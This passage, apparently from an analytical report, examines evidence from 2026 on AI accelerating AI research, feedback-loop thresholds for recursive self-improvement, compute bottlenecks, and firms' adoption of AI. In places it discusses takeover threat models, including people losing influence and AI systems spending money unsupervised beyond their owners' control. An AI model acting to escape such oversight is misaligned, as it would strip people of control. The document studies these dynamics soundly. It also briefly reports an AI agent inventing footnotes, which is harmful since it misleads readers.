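In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects that people in these scenarios put up too little resistance. He points out that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the loss of influence worse but almost none that slows it down. He expects political movements, conflict and reversals, and thinks they could begin before the technology is ready. The expectation of very powerful AI could be enough to cause upheaval, just as a rumour can ruin a sound bank if enough customers believe it.

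This criticism is only partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and organise, and much of their argument is about why that might fail, but they say far less about how resistance could succeed. Its chances depend a great deal on timing, because strikes and protests are powerful while firms and governments still need people, and much weaker once AI runs the factories and the police. If AI replaced office workers years before it replaced soldiers and electricians, people would have both a reason to resist and the means to do it.

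Researchers have done more to describe the mechanism than to test it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) turns part of it into a flowchart, in which capable AI spreads widely, takes people's jobs and leaves them unable to afford what they need to survive. The flowchart is not evidence that this will happen. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, has described early work on an index of how much influence people are losing. He also hopes to train language models only on text from before a given year, such as 1950, and test how well they forecast what happened next.

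Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring, among other things, labour's share of national income, the proportion of major business decisions that AI makes, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. A fall in labour's share wouldn't distinguish their scenario from Davidson's, because the money might be going to human shareholders. A rise in unsupervised spending would be more informative, particularly if owners tried to stop it and couldn't.

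## What AI companies' own research shows about self-improvement

In 2026 AI companies began publishing figures on how much AI helps them build better AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, contains some of the most detailed figures and describes how much development work the company had handed to its model, Claude.

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its main codebase, up from the low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024.

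Anthropic admits that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code regardless of their value. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, still thought it was informative. Using standard economic assumptions, he calculated that if a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, coding agents alone must have more than doubled what a researcher gets done, though others at METR disagree.

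That condition is doubtful, because when AI makes code easier to write, people write things they would once have skipped. In April, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought the same work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic is unlikely to have assigned an engineer to it for that long, so the fixes improved its software but didn't save it four years of research.

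### What researchers say about their own output

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview, its best model at the time, than they would have with no AI. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because many people may not have thought hard about the question.

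Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that the productivity gain was much smaller than 4x. It estimates, with little confidence, that AI made researchers' labour about 1.55 times as fast, or 1.75 times for research engineering alone.

METR (2026), a survey of technical workers published in May, also found smaller gains than Anthropic's poll, ranging from 1.4 to 2 times. It asked separately about speed and value, because people may use AI to quickly do extra tasks that have little value. Anthropic's staff were using a model that most other workers didn't have, so some of the difference may be real.

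People tend to overstate how much AI raises their productivity. In an earlier METR experiment, AI lowered the productivity of experienced programmers. METR (2026) also criticised a previous Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk.

### Running experiments and choosing them

Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible without failing the correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. These results are a fair comparison between models and with people, and they show that Claude went from useful to superhuman on this task in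 under a year. The 52-fold figure depends on how much waste the original code contained, so it doesn't mean that real training would run 52 times as fast.

Claude has also carried out a research project with less direction. Anthropic had a group of Claude agents work on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The score was the share of a performance gap they closed. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing power. They designed every experiment themselves, though people had chosen the problem and the scoring. The result didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models.

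Anthropic also tested research judgement. It found 129 moments in real sessions from early 2026 when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed various Claude models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than what the researcher had done. It judged the suggestion better 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview.

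Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researchers had gone wrong, so these percentages don't show that Claude has better judgement than they do. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move had been strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. At win rates of 64% and 20%, Claude's suggestions would beat the researchers' more often than not only if the researchers went wrong in about two-thirds of their decisions. The rise from 51% to 64% in five months is better evidence of progress, because every model faced the same 129 moments.

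Anthropic doubts that weak judgement would hold AI back for long, because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and Claude is already good at that. But the work left to people limits the total gain. Anthropic has already run into this limit, because its staff can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

### Time horizons

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, is a more standard measure of what AI can do alone. In November 2026, METR reported that this horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. It had been about an hour in March 2025, and public models had since reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

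Doubling every 3.6 months means growing tenfold in a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites earlier METR estimates of a doubling every 196 days over 2019 to 2025 and every 131 days since 2023, so growth has sped up. If the latest rate continued, AI would be able to do a month of full-time work about ten months after the November report.

The horizon is a better measure of how well AI does tasks with checkable answers than of how well it does research. Epoch AI points out that training a small model is very different from coordinating five projects at once in a million lines of code with no clear test of success. A record of how much AI contributes to each part of a researcher's job would be more useful. Anthropic has made one, with 378 categories of work weighted by staff time, but according to Tadepalli it has published only the totals.

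### Is AI progress getting faster?

If AI makes researchers much more productive, AI models should be improving faster. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 to find out whether the company's models were, interviewing about 15 employees and examining data on unreleased models, computing power and staffing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives a central estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

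METR estimated how fast Anthropic's models are improving using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the models' scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models gave a figure of 1.4. One possible reason for the difference is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the change.

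METR thought AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, though other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. Outsiders can't check the 80% estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

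A factor of two is also the threshold for dramatically accelerated progress in Anthropic's safety policy, provided that AI is plausibly the cause. In August the company said in a public document that it had not reached this threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic called it plausible in the private version of that document that it had, and that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

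Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that AI wrote most of its production code but had not significantly sped up its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had kept rising at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Gemini 4 Argon had scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment. A company can therefore hand most of its coding to AI without its AI improving much faster, so Anthropic's 80% figure is a poor guide to how fast its research is advancing.

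In an interview published in late November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains. Both statements could be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, AI might be contributing a great deal but only keeping progress at its old pace. The October report deserves more weight, though, because it rested on an index, while Kavukcuoglu gave no comparable measurement.

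OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing power spent on running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. That suggests its researchers find AI much more useful than before. But OpenAI didn't give the share itself, which can't have been above 1% at the start and may still be small.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling what researchers can do. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out the reasoning:

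1. Capabilities depend on both computing power and algorithms, and AI researchers speed up only the algorithms. If algorithms normally provide half of all progress, they must improve three times as fast to double the total. If they provide two-thirds, they must improve two and a half times as fast.
2. Better algorithms need experiments as well as ideas. If labour and chips for experiments matter equally, researchers' uplift has to be the square of the increase in algorithmic progress, which is roughly six to nine times here.
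3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift must keep growing just to hold the new pace.

Cotra concludes that Anthropic's researchers may now have an uplift of about 10, though she thinks the number is very uncertain. Staff have informally reported an uplift of about 12. The table applies the first two steps to the uplift estimates so far.

| Estimate of researchers' uplift | Overall progress if algorithms provide half | Overall progress if they provide two-thirds |
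|---|---|---|
| 1.55 times (Redwood Research's guess) | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| 2 times (top of METR's survey range) | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |
| 4 times (Anthropic's March poll) | 1.5 times | 1.7 times |
| 12 times (informal reports from staff) | 2.2 times | 2.6 times |

METR's factor of two is hard to reconcile with the lower estimates unless uplift rose very quickly between spring and autumn. It may have, since Anthropic's internal models improved over the summer. But METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 includes every estimate in the table, so the benchmark data alone can't settle the question.

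The finding does change the comparison with *AI 2027*, in which OpenBrain's algorithmic speed-up rises from 1.5x in early 2026 to 3x in January 2027. Cotra's figure for Anthropic in October 2026 is 2x to 3x, which puts events roughly on the story's schedule by this measure. Earlier in the year, the AI Futures Project had thought events were well behind that schedule. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considers them several months ahead of it.

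It is also faster than most forecasters expected. In August 2025, METR asked experts and people with strong forecasting records how likely it was that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the forecasters. The doubling is smaller than the increase METR asked about, but it came three years before the deadline.

### The core feedback loop

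AI progress can be fast, and even speed up for a while, without sustaining its own acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues set out a test for self-sustaining acceleration based on what they call the *core feedback loop*. In this loop, better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms.

The strength of each link is an *elasticity*, which is the percentage change in one thing that a 1% change in another causes. The test multiplies three of them:

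return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

Suppose people make the algorithms 10% more efficient and the product is 0.6. That improvement leads to another of about 6%, then 3.6%, and so on. The improvements shrink toward zero and total about 25%. If the product were 1.2, each improvement would be larger than the one before.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, independently arrives at a very similar threshold, which he compares to the reproduction number of a population. He stresses that fast progress isn't evidence that a company is above the threshold. A company could progress quickly with a product below 1 by hiring people and buying chips, while another could be above 1 and notice nothing unusual for some time. So METR's factor of two doesn't show that Anthropic has reached self-sustaining acceleration.

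### Nine per cent against fifteen

Cunningham and colleagues estimated two of the three terms from published data. The *return to research* is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. Both were roughly tripling each year, so Cunningham and colleagues set the return at 1.

The effect of algorithms on capability was set at 6.5, a value taken from the relationship between computing power and the Epoch Capabilities Index. At that value, doubling effective compute adds about 4.5 points to the index.

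They had almost no direct evidence about how much improvements in AI increase research effort, so they calculated how large that effect would need to be. Since 1 × 6.5 × the effect has to exceed 1, the effect has to exceed about 0.15, which means each additional point on the index must increase research effort by more than about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would pass the test if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 raised its research productivity by more than about 15%.

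To see how close that was, they compared Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 and which scores 16 points lower. Studies from that time had not shown a clear gain from AI, so they assumed a starting uplift of 1, meaning no gain, and took the fourfold uplift from Anthropic's poll as the end point. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded, so the loop was at nearly 60% of the strength it needed.

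Even 9% a point is generous. Cunningham and colleagues think the poll's fourfold answer is very likely too high. That answer also measures how much more people get done, and people are only one input to research. If people and chips for experiments each account for half of the input, a fourfold uplift only doubles research effort, which is about 4% a point. The poll was also about Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for Claude Opus 4.8.

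### What would change the result

The return to research is one reason to distrust the threshold. Published estimates of how fast algorithms improve range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. Recent growth in research inputs is also uncertain, particularly now that companies use much more computing power to run AI for their own researchers. The table shows the same formula's results with other values.

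| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Yearly growth in research inputs | Gain in research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | threefold | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | threefold | 18% |
| threefold | threefold | 15% |
| threefold | fivefold | 23% |
| tenfold | threefold | 7% |

The 9% from the poll would already be enough under the highest estimate of algorithmic progress, but under the lowest, AI would have to become far more useful to researchers with every point.

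The other reason is that 9% is an average over more than a year, while the test depends on what the latest index point adds, and the effect of each point has probably been growing. If the uplift tripled from 4 to 12 over fewer than about seven points, each one would have added more than 15%, and the loop would have passed the threshold during 2026. Both uplift figures are people's impressions of their own work, and the 12 is informal, but they show how the loop could have been below the threshold on average and above it by the autumn.

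AI companies could settle much of this by publishing how they divide their research budgets between staff, experiments and running AI. An even better test would be to give a newer model to randomly chosen researchers and measure how much the extra capability adds to their work.

### Returns to software research

The dispute over whether AI research can accelerate on a fixed stock of chips predates these measurements. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, examines the question assuming that AI already does all the research. As in Davidson's 2023 model, research accelerates only if each doubling of cumulative research yields more than one doubling of software efficiency.

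Eth and Davidson's estimate was between 1 and 4. Tadepalli lists other central estimates from 0.83, based on chess programs, to 1.89, based on language models. Nearly all the studies' ranges include the threshold of 1, so we can't tell from history which side of it AI research is on.

Tadepalli's own model treats research as many tasks that can't easily substitute for one another, and it doesn't assume that AI can do all of them. The slower of two kinds of progress sets the pace. AI must become able to do more of the tasks, or the ones left to people will hold back the rest. It must also need less computing power to run, because a fixed number of chips has to cover more tasks as automation spreads.

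An explosion requires a return above 1 both for doing more tasks and for running AI more cheaply. From recent data, Tadepalli estimates these returns at 3.45 and only 1.07, respectively. When he varied the inputs over plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of cases. He says this figure is the share of cases drawn from the published evidence, not the probability of an explosion. The rate at which AI becomes cheaper to run accounts for 45% of the uncertainty.

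The evidence for the 3.45 figure is weaker than it looks. Tadepalli used the lengths of 96 tasks in METR's tests to convert time horizons into a share of research tasks. Those lengths imply that each doubling of the horizon lets AI do about 60% of the work still left to people. At the latest rate, three doublings take about 11 months and would leave people with 6% of what they do now. But METR had to choose tasks it could pay people to complete under timed conditions, so long projects are probably much rarer in its tests than in real research. A lower figure for this part could make human work the bottleneck after all.

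### Are chips the bottleneck?

Tadepalli's model also leaves out the chips used for training and experiments, where the disagreement is sharpest. An estimate that compares improvements in algorithms with growth in the number of researchers may credit the researchers with progress that extra experiments made possible. OpenAI is estimated to have used about 10% of its research computing power in 2024 on final training runs, with most of the rest going to experiments.

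In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well researchers can replace chips. If companies could easily swap one for the other, they should have shifted their spending towards chips as chips became cheaper relative to researchers' salaries. Depending on the assumptions, the data fitted either easy substitution or none.

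The speed of self-improvement depends heavily on how large experiments have to be. Researchers can run more tests each year on the same chips if they can test their ideas on small models. But if an idea has to be tested on something close to the largest model, each experiment needs more computing power as models grow, and thousands of AI researchers would spend much of their time waiting for experiments to run.

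Work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues supports the pessimists. They found that algorithmic improvements have helped large training runs much more than small ones, with efficiency in the first stage of training growing about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but 1.5-fold at small scale. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an improvement helps only if there is enough training compute to use it. In that case, an AI company that stopped adding chips would reach a ceiling, however good its algorithms became.

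However, METR saw no bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding is better evidence about the near future than an estimate based on old prices. But Anthropic was still adding chips, so this finding doesn't show what would happen if a company couldn't add more.

Companies could measure how much researchers and computing power each contribute to progress by randomly varying how much of each their teams get. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this would be expensive, so they suggest asking research managers instead how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

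### How quickly the loop can turn

Even a loop that passes the test can't run arbitrarily fast. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) highlights the *generation time*, how long one AI system takes to produce the next. Many economic models treat improvement as continuous, so any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity by a particular date. Ord shows that this result comes from the modelers' choice of equations.

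If the generation time is fixed, capability can never reach infinity. Suppose that each new AI takes three months to build, and that successive generations are 2, 4, 8 and 16 times as capable as the one before. After a year the AI is 1,024 times as capable, which is an enormous but finite increase. An explosion in the strict sense would require the generation time to shrink towards zero, but training runs and tests limit how short it can get.

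Burtsev's model leads to a similar limit. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a development cycle of six months, an improvement can multiply by at most 1.5 every six months, no matter how many researchers or chips the company has.

These results weaken the case for a takeover within days, as in Bostrom's fast takeoff, but they are much weaker evidence against one within a year or two. Ord also notes that larger jumps between successive models would give society less chance to learn from moderately powerful AI.

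### The loop through revenue and chips

The analysis so far holds the number of chips fixed, but a company can sell better AI and use the revenue to buy more chips and data, which make the next AI better. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues worked out how such feedback loops combine in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), and Cunningham and colleagues use their method. Several loops that are each too weak to sustain acceleration can sustain it together.

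For a single company, this loop depends on the company's own revenue, so it can run without AI transforming the economy. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) describes the loop as a flywheel already in motion.

Cunningham and colleagues didn't estimate the strength of the revenue loop, but their formula gives a rough idea of how strong it would have to be. The core loop was at nearly 0.6, so the other loops would have to supply a little over 0.4 to bring the total to 1. If revenue acted only by paying for larger training runs, each index point would need to raise the company's chip budget by 6 or 7%. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year. If better models caused all of that growth, and the index rose by 16 points in the same year, each point would have raised revenue by about 7%.

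So the revenue loop might be strong enough to make up the difference. The calculation overstates its strength, though, because revenue also grows as customers get used to AI they already have, and AI companies still get most of their budgets from investors. The loop is also slow because it depends on building chips and data centres. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

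The argument over chips matters to the order of events mainly because it affects how much money a company needs to accelerate. If AI researchers can make progress without many more experiments, a company could accelerate in private while earning little. If they can't, the company has to keep paying for chips, which it can do only as long as customers buy its AI or investors believe they will. A period of deployment would then help make self-improvement possible.

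Improvements also pass between companies through published research, shared software and staff who change jobs. Burtsev shows that this can push an industry over the threshold even when no company has crossed it alone. Suppose each improvement at one of two companies leads to further improvement 0.6 times as large at that company and 0.5 times as large at the other. Improvements would shrink with each round if they stayed within one company, but the total across both is 1.1, so they grow as they circulate. This is close to Hanson's 2008 argument that AI would improve through many developers building on one another's work.

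### Acceleration that the economy might not notice

The core loop needs only *narrow* capabilities, meaning those that help improve algorithms. The test has no term for whether AI can run a warehouse or manage a hospital. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think narrow capabilities are more likely than *broad* ones to accelerate in the near term. AI might improve quickly at mathematics, programming and other work whose results can be checked quickly, while barely improving at messier work.

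Broad capabilities will also accelerate only if better algorithms keep improving them at roughly the same rate. That might not happen if broad skills depend on data that AI companies don't have, which is much the same as Reed's argument about learning from use. Broad capabilities might also accelerate suddenly if a narrow system optimizing its benchmark scores discovered how to learn from very little experience.

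A narrow acceleration may also be short. Suppose training an AI involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process no longer needed any computing power, training would become only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect *growth spurts* of this kind, in which progress speeds up until the parts that AI can't improve limit further gains.

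Anthropic expects change in the wider world to lag behind progress in its laboratory, even if AI takes over its research completely. It writes that more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use or make an election happen sooner. In its most cautious scenario, by contrast, AI progress stalls while firms spend years putting existing models to work. Anthropic thinks this scenario is unlikely.

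The evidence from 2026 is consistent with acceleration on a narrow range of tasks. METR's factor of two applies to well-specified tasks, and its 27-hour horizon applies to tasks with checkable answers. Anthropic's 52-fold speed-up applies to a program whose running time was measured.

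## How far firms had put AI to work by late 2026

By late 2026, AI could finish a good deal of paid computer work that it couldn't a year earlier, yet most firms said it had changed little for them. AI's abilities, firms' use of it, their spending on it, and its effects on output and jobs were changing at very different speeds, so how far a deployment period had begun depends on which of these one measures.

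### Freelance projects that AI can finish

The Remote Labor Index covers messy work that clients paid for, unlike most tests inside AI companies. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, built it with the data company Scale AI. It contains 240 finished freelance projects, most from workers on the platform Upwork (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, *Remote Labor Index*, 2025). The projects include 3D product models, animated advertisements, floor plans and small games. Each comes with the client's brief, the files the client supplied and the work a professional delivered. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, though some took more than 100 hours.

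An AI agent receives the brief and the files and must submit finished work. Three people compare this work with the professional's version and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's. The score is the share of projects that pass, with no partial credit.

In October 2025 the best AI agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the AI deliverables they analysed and missing parts in 36%. Some files were corrupt, and some videos ran for eight seconds when the client wanted eight minutes. By November 2026 the best score had risen to 41.3%.

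| Published | Best model tested | Projects that passed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| First half of 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* attributes some of the rise up to July to better testing conditions. Each model now had up to 24 hours, a desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. The newsletter Import AI (2026) gives a slightly higher July figure of 16.1%.

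The latest rise is harder to attribute to testing conditions. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists 17.9% for the previous version, Fable 5.1, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.2 roughly doubled the best previous score.

The index leaves out physical work and anything that requires talking to a client or working in a team, so an AI could pass every project and still be worse than people at many remote jobs. Models in the July tests did no worse on projects that had taken professionals longer, unlike in METR's time horizons, where longer tasks are harder for AI. The models still could not transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they finished in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours.

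### How much firms use it

About 70% of firms use AI, according to a survey of more than 5,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia by Yotzov and colleagues (2026). The figure includes both firms whose staff sometimes ask a chatbot for help and firms that have rebuilt their software departments around AI agents. The executives themselves used AI for an average of an hour and a half a week.

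Spending is a better guide to how heavily firms use AI. According to the prospectus for its share sale, Anthropic had 11,900 customers that each brought in more than $100,000 a year, up from 950 a year earlier (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). About 1,900 spent more than $1 million, and roughly 250 spent more than $10 million (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

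Much of this growth came from existing customers, who were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier (a net revenue retention of about 900%). Anthropic earns most of its income by charging for each token, a small chunk of text that a model reads or writes, so that income reflects work that AI did rather than unused subscriptions.

Even so, 11,900 is a small number when the United States alone has about six million firms with employees. A deployment period is well under way in thousands of firms, especially in their software departments. In most others, some of the staff use AI for part of the week.

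### Who pays for the computing power

Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 12 times as much as a year before. Quarterly growth had fallen from 144% to 47% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*), but at 47% a quarter, revenue would still more than quadruple in a year. Lower prices and discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million, so customers' use grew faster than their spending.

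Self-improvement may depend on a steady supply of new chips, so it matters who pays for them. Anthropic quickly shifted from paying for computing with investors' money to paying with customers' money. In the last quarter of 2025 it earned less than 70 cents for every dollar it spent on computing, but by the second quarter of 2026 it earned about $2.08. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) puts its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 at $33.2 billion and its operating expenses at $34.5 billion, more than half of them for computing and infrastructure. Revenue therefore covered 96% of those expenses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand.

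OpenAI depended much more on investors in 2025. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* cites a leaked financial statement showing revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, so customers paid for 38% of its costs. Anthropic was also losing money that year, so the difference may be due more to the year than to the company.

Anthropic will still need investors to grow as planned. It has signed commitments worth $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and $69.8 billion of that is due by the end of September 2027. A year of revenue at the third-quarter rate would come to about $68 billion, slightly less than the amount due, even before paying salaries. In November the company raised $81 billion by selling shares at a $1.5 trillion valuation, Krudy (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*. The buyers are betting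 that firms will want far more AI than they use now. Anthropic had warned them that it didn't expect revenue to keep growing at comparable rates.

Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a plan for "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. By his account, Anthropic says it will lose to rivals if it fails to do this. In the November version, the company added that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Customers are therefore already paying for research that could begin a self-improvement phase, before AI has transformed most of their businesses.

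### Output

In a survey by Yotzov and colleagues, about nine in ten executives said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment. Many people had expected more because of studies of individual workers. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, for instance, followed 5,179 customer support agents and found that AI raised their output by 14% on average and by 34% among novices, though the most experienced agents showed no measurable gain.

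Timing explains part of the difference, because the executives answered before the much stronger models of mid-2026 came out. Extra output from one worker can also be lost before it reaches a customer. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match.

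Release counts are a crude measure, since each release may contain more than it used to. The downloads are a better measure, and they suggest that users weren't getting much more software they wanted, even in the industry where AI is strongest.

### The steps that AI doesn't do

Simple arithmetic accounts for much of this loss. If AI makes a share *s* of the work *k* times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job goes this many times as fast:

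1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

Suppose coding has become 2.8 times as fast, the top of the range Demirer and colleagues found, and releases come 1.3 times as often. Coding must then have been about 36% of the work that goes into a release. The other 64% would be tasks such as deciding what to build, testing it and reviewing the code. If coding became ten times as fast, releases would come about 1.5 times as often as before AI, and even instant coding would only raise that to 1.6 times.

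The same formula implies that large gains can come late. If AI does 80% of a job instantly, the whole job can be done at most five times as fast, and at 95% the limit rises to 20 times. A firm might automate most of a process with modest results, then see output rise sharply once AI can do the last few steps.

People often can't list those steps in advance. In February, an Epoch AI writer tried to hand three parts of the job to AI for *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026). Claude Code rebuilt an interactive web page for the economic model GATE, but its results differed from the real model's. After about forty comments, Claude's draft of an article still had so many small errors that the writer would rather have started again.

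The dullest task, copying a finished article into a newsletter, also went badly. ChatGPT's agent invented the footnotes, and its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent them to more than ten thousand subscribers. The writer expected that once AI could do such tasks, the job would shift to what AI still couldn't do, such as asking a good follow-up question in an interview.

AI has become much better at operating ordinary software since then. Fable 5.2 scores 89% on part of OSWorld, a test of that skill. But firms still have reason to keep a person supervising it when one wrong click can affect every customer.

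Checking AI's work can take nearly as much skill as doing it. The Center for AI Safety tried using an AI judge to score the Remote Labor Index, and the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.3%. For one bathroom design, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator, supposedly showing its 3D model, and a client would have had to open the model itself to see that it was misshapen.

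Failed attempts also raise the cost of each acceptable project. In the July tests, Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project, and only 15.8% of its attempts passed. If every attempt had used the full budget, each acceptable project would have cost about $950, compared with the $633 that professionals charged on average. At Fable 5.2's pass rate and the same budget, the cost would be about $360, but someone would still have to find and redo the 59% of projects that fail. At these costs, automation has only just become worthwhile for an average project, and it still isn't worthwhile for the median project, priced at $200.

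Where the law makes a person responsible for the work, checking what AI produces can take up most of the time saved. A structural engineer needs a few seconds to sign a drawing but perhaps hours to be sure it is safe. If AI produces the drawing in a minute, the time the job takes depends mostly on how carefully the engineer checks it. A firm could speed up the checking if it had good evidence of how often the AI is wrong, but it can only collect that evidence by using the AI and checking the results.

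Rules about data can also keep firms from using the best models. By default, Anthropic stores what customers send to its Fable models for 30 days so that it can monitor for misuse, and some firms can't allow that. Mowshowitz mentions this as one possible reason for the slower growth in the third quarter. Anthropic has exempted some customers while it prepares a version of the monitoring that keeps the data on customers' own systems.

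Reorganisation usually takes longest. Sinsky and colleagues (2016) observed 57 American doctors for 430 hours and found that they spent 49% of the working day on records and desk work and 27% face to face with patients. If AI did all the desk work, each doctor would have time for nearly twice as many patients. The clinic would then need more rooms and nurses, a different appointment system and funding for the extra visits. The study measured how doctors spend their time now, not how little of it each patient needs, so a clinic designed around AI might see far more than twice as many patients, but creating one would take reorganisation as well as software.

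### Jobs for young people

In August 2026 the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Exposed jobs are those with many tasks that AI can do, such as programming. The researchers found no widespread displacement of workers.

In France, according to the Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026), permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount. This is consistent with firms keeping their existing staff and hiring fewer beginners, which would also explain how young workers in America could do badly without widespread displacement.

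Statistics Canada was more sceptical. In 2026 it found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. The disagreement is largely about other possible causes. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology firms that had hired heavily during the pandemic began cutting back, so young programmers would have had trouble finding work even without AI. Comparing jobs exposed to AI with other jobs removes the effect of a generally weak job market, but not the effect of a slump that hit exposed industries hardest.

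The timing also makes it less likely that AI caused the whole gap. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and three years later the best agent still failed 97% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. If much of the gap opened early, AI can't have caused it by doing beginners' whole jobs. It might instead have helped experienced staff enough that firms needed fewer assistants, or managers might have stopped hiring because they expected better AI soon.

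AI has probably reduced demand for beginners in some occupations, though by less than 19%. There is no good evidence yet that it has reduced total employment. Comparing firms that adopted AI early with similar firms that didn't would be more convincing than comparing occupations again.

### What executives and AI specialists expect

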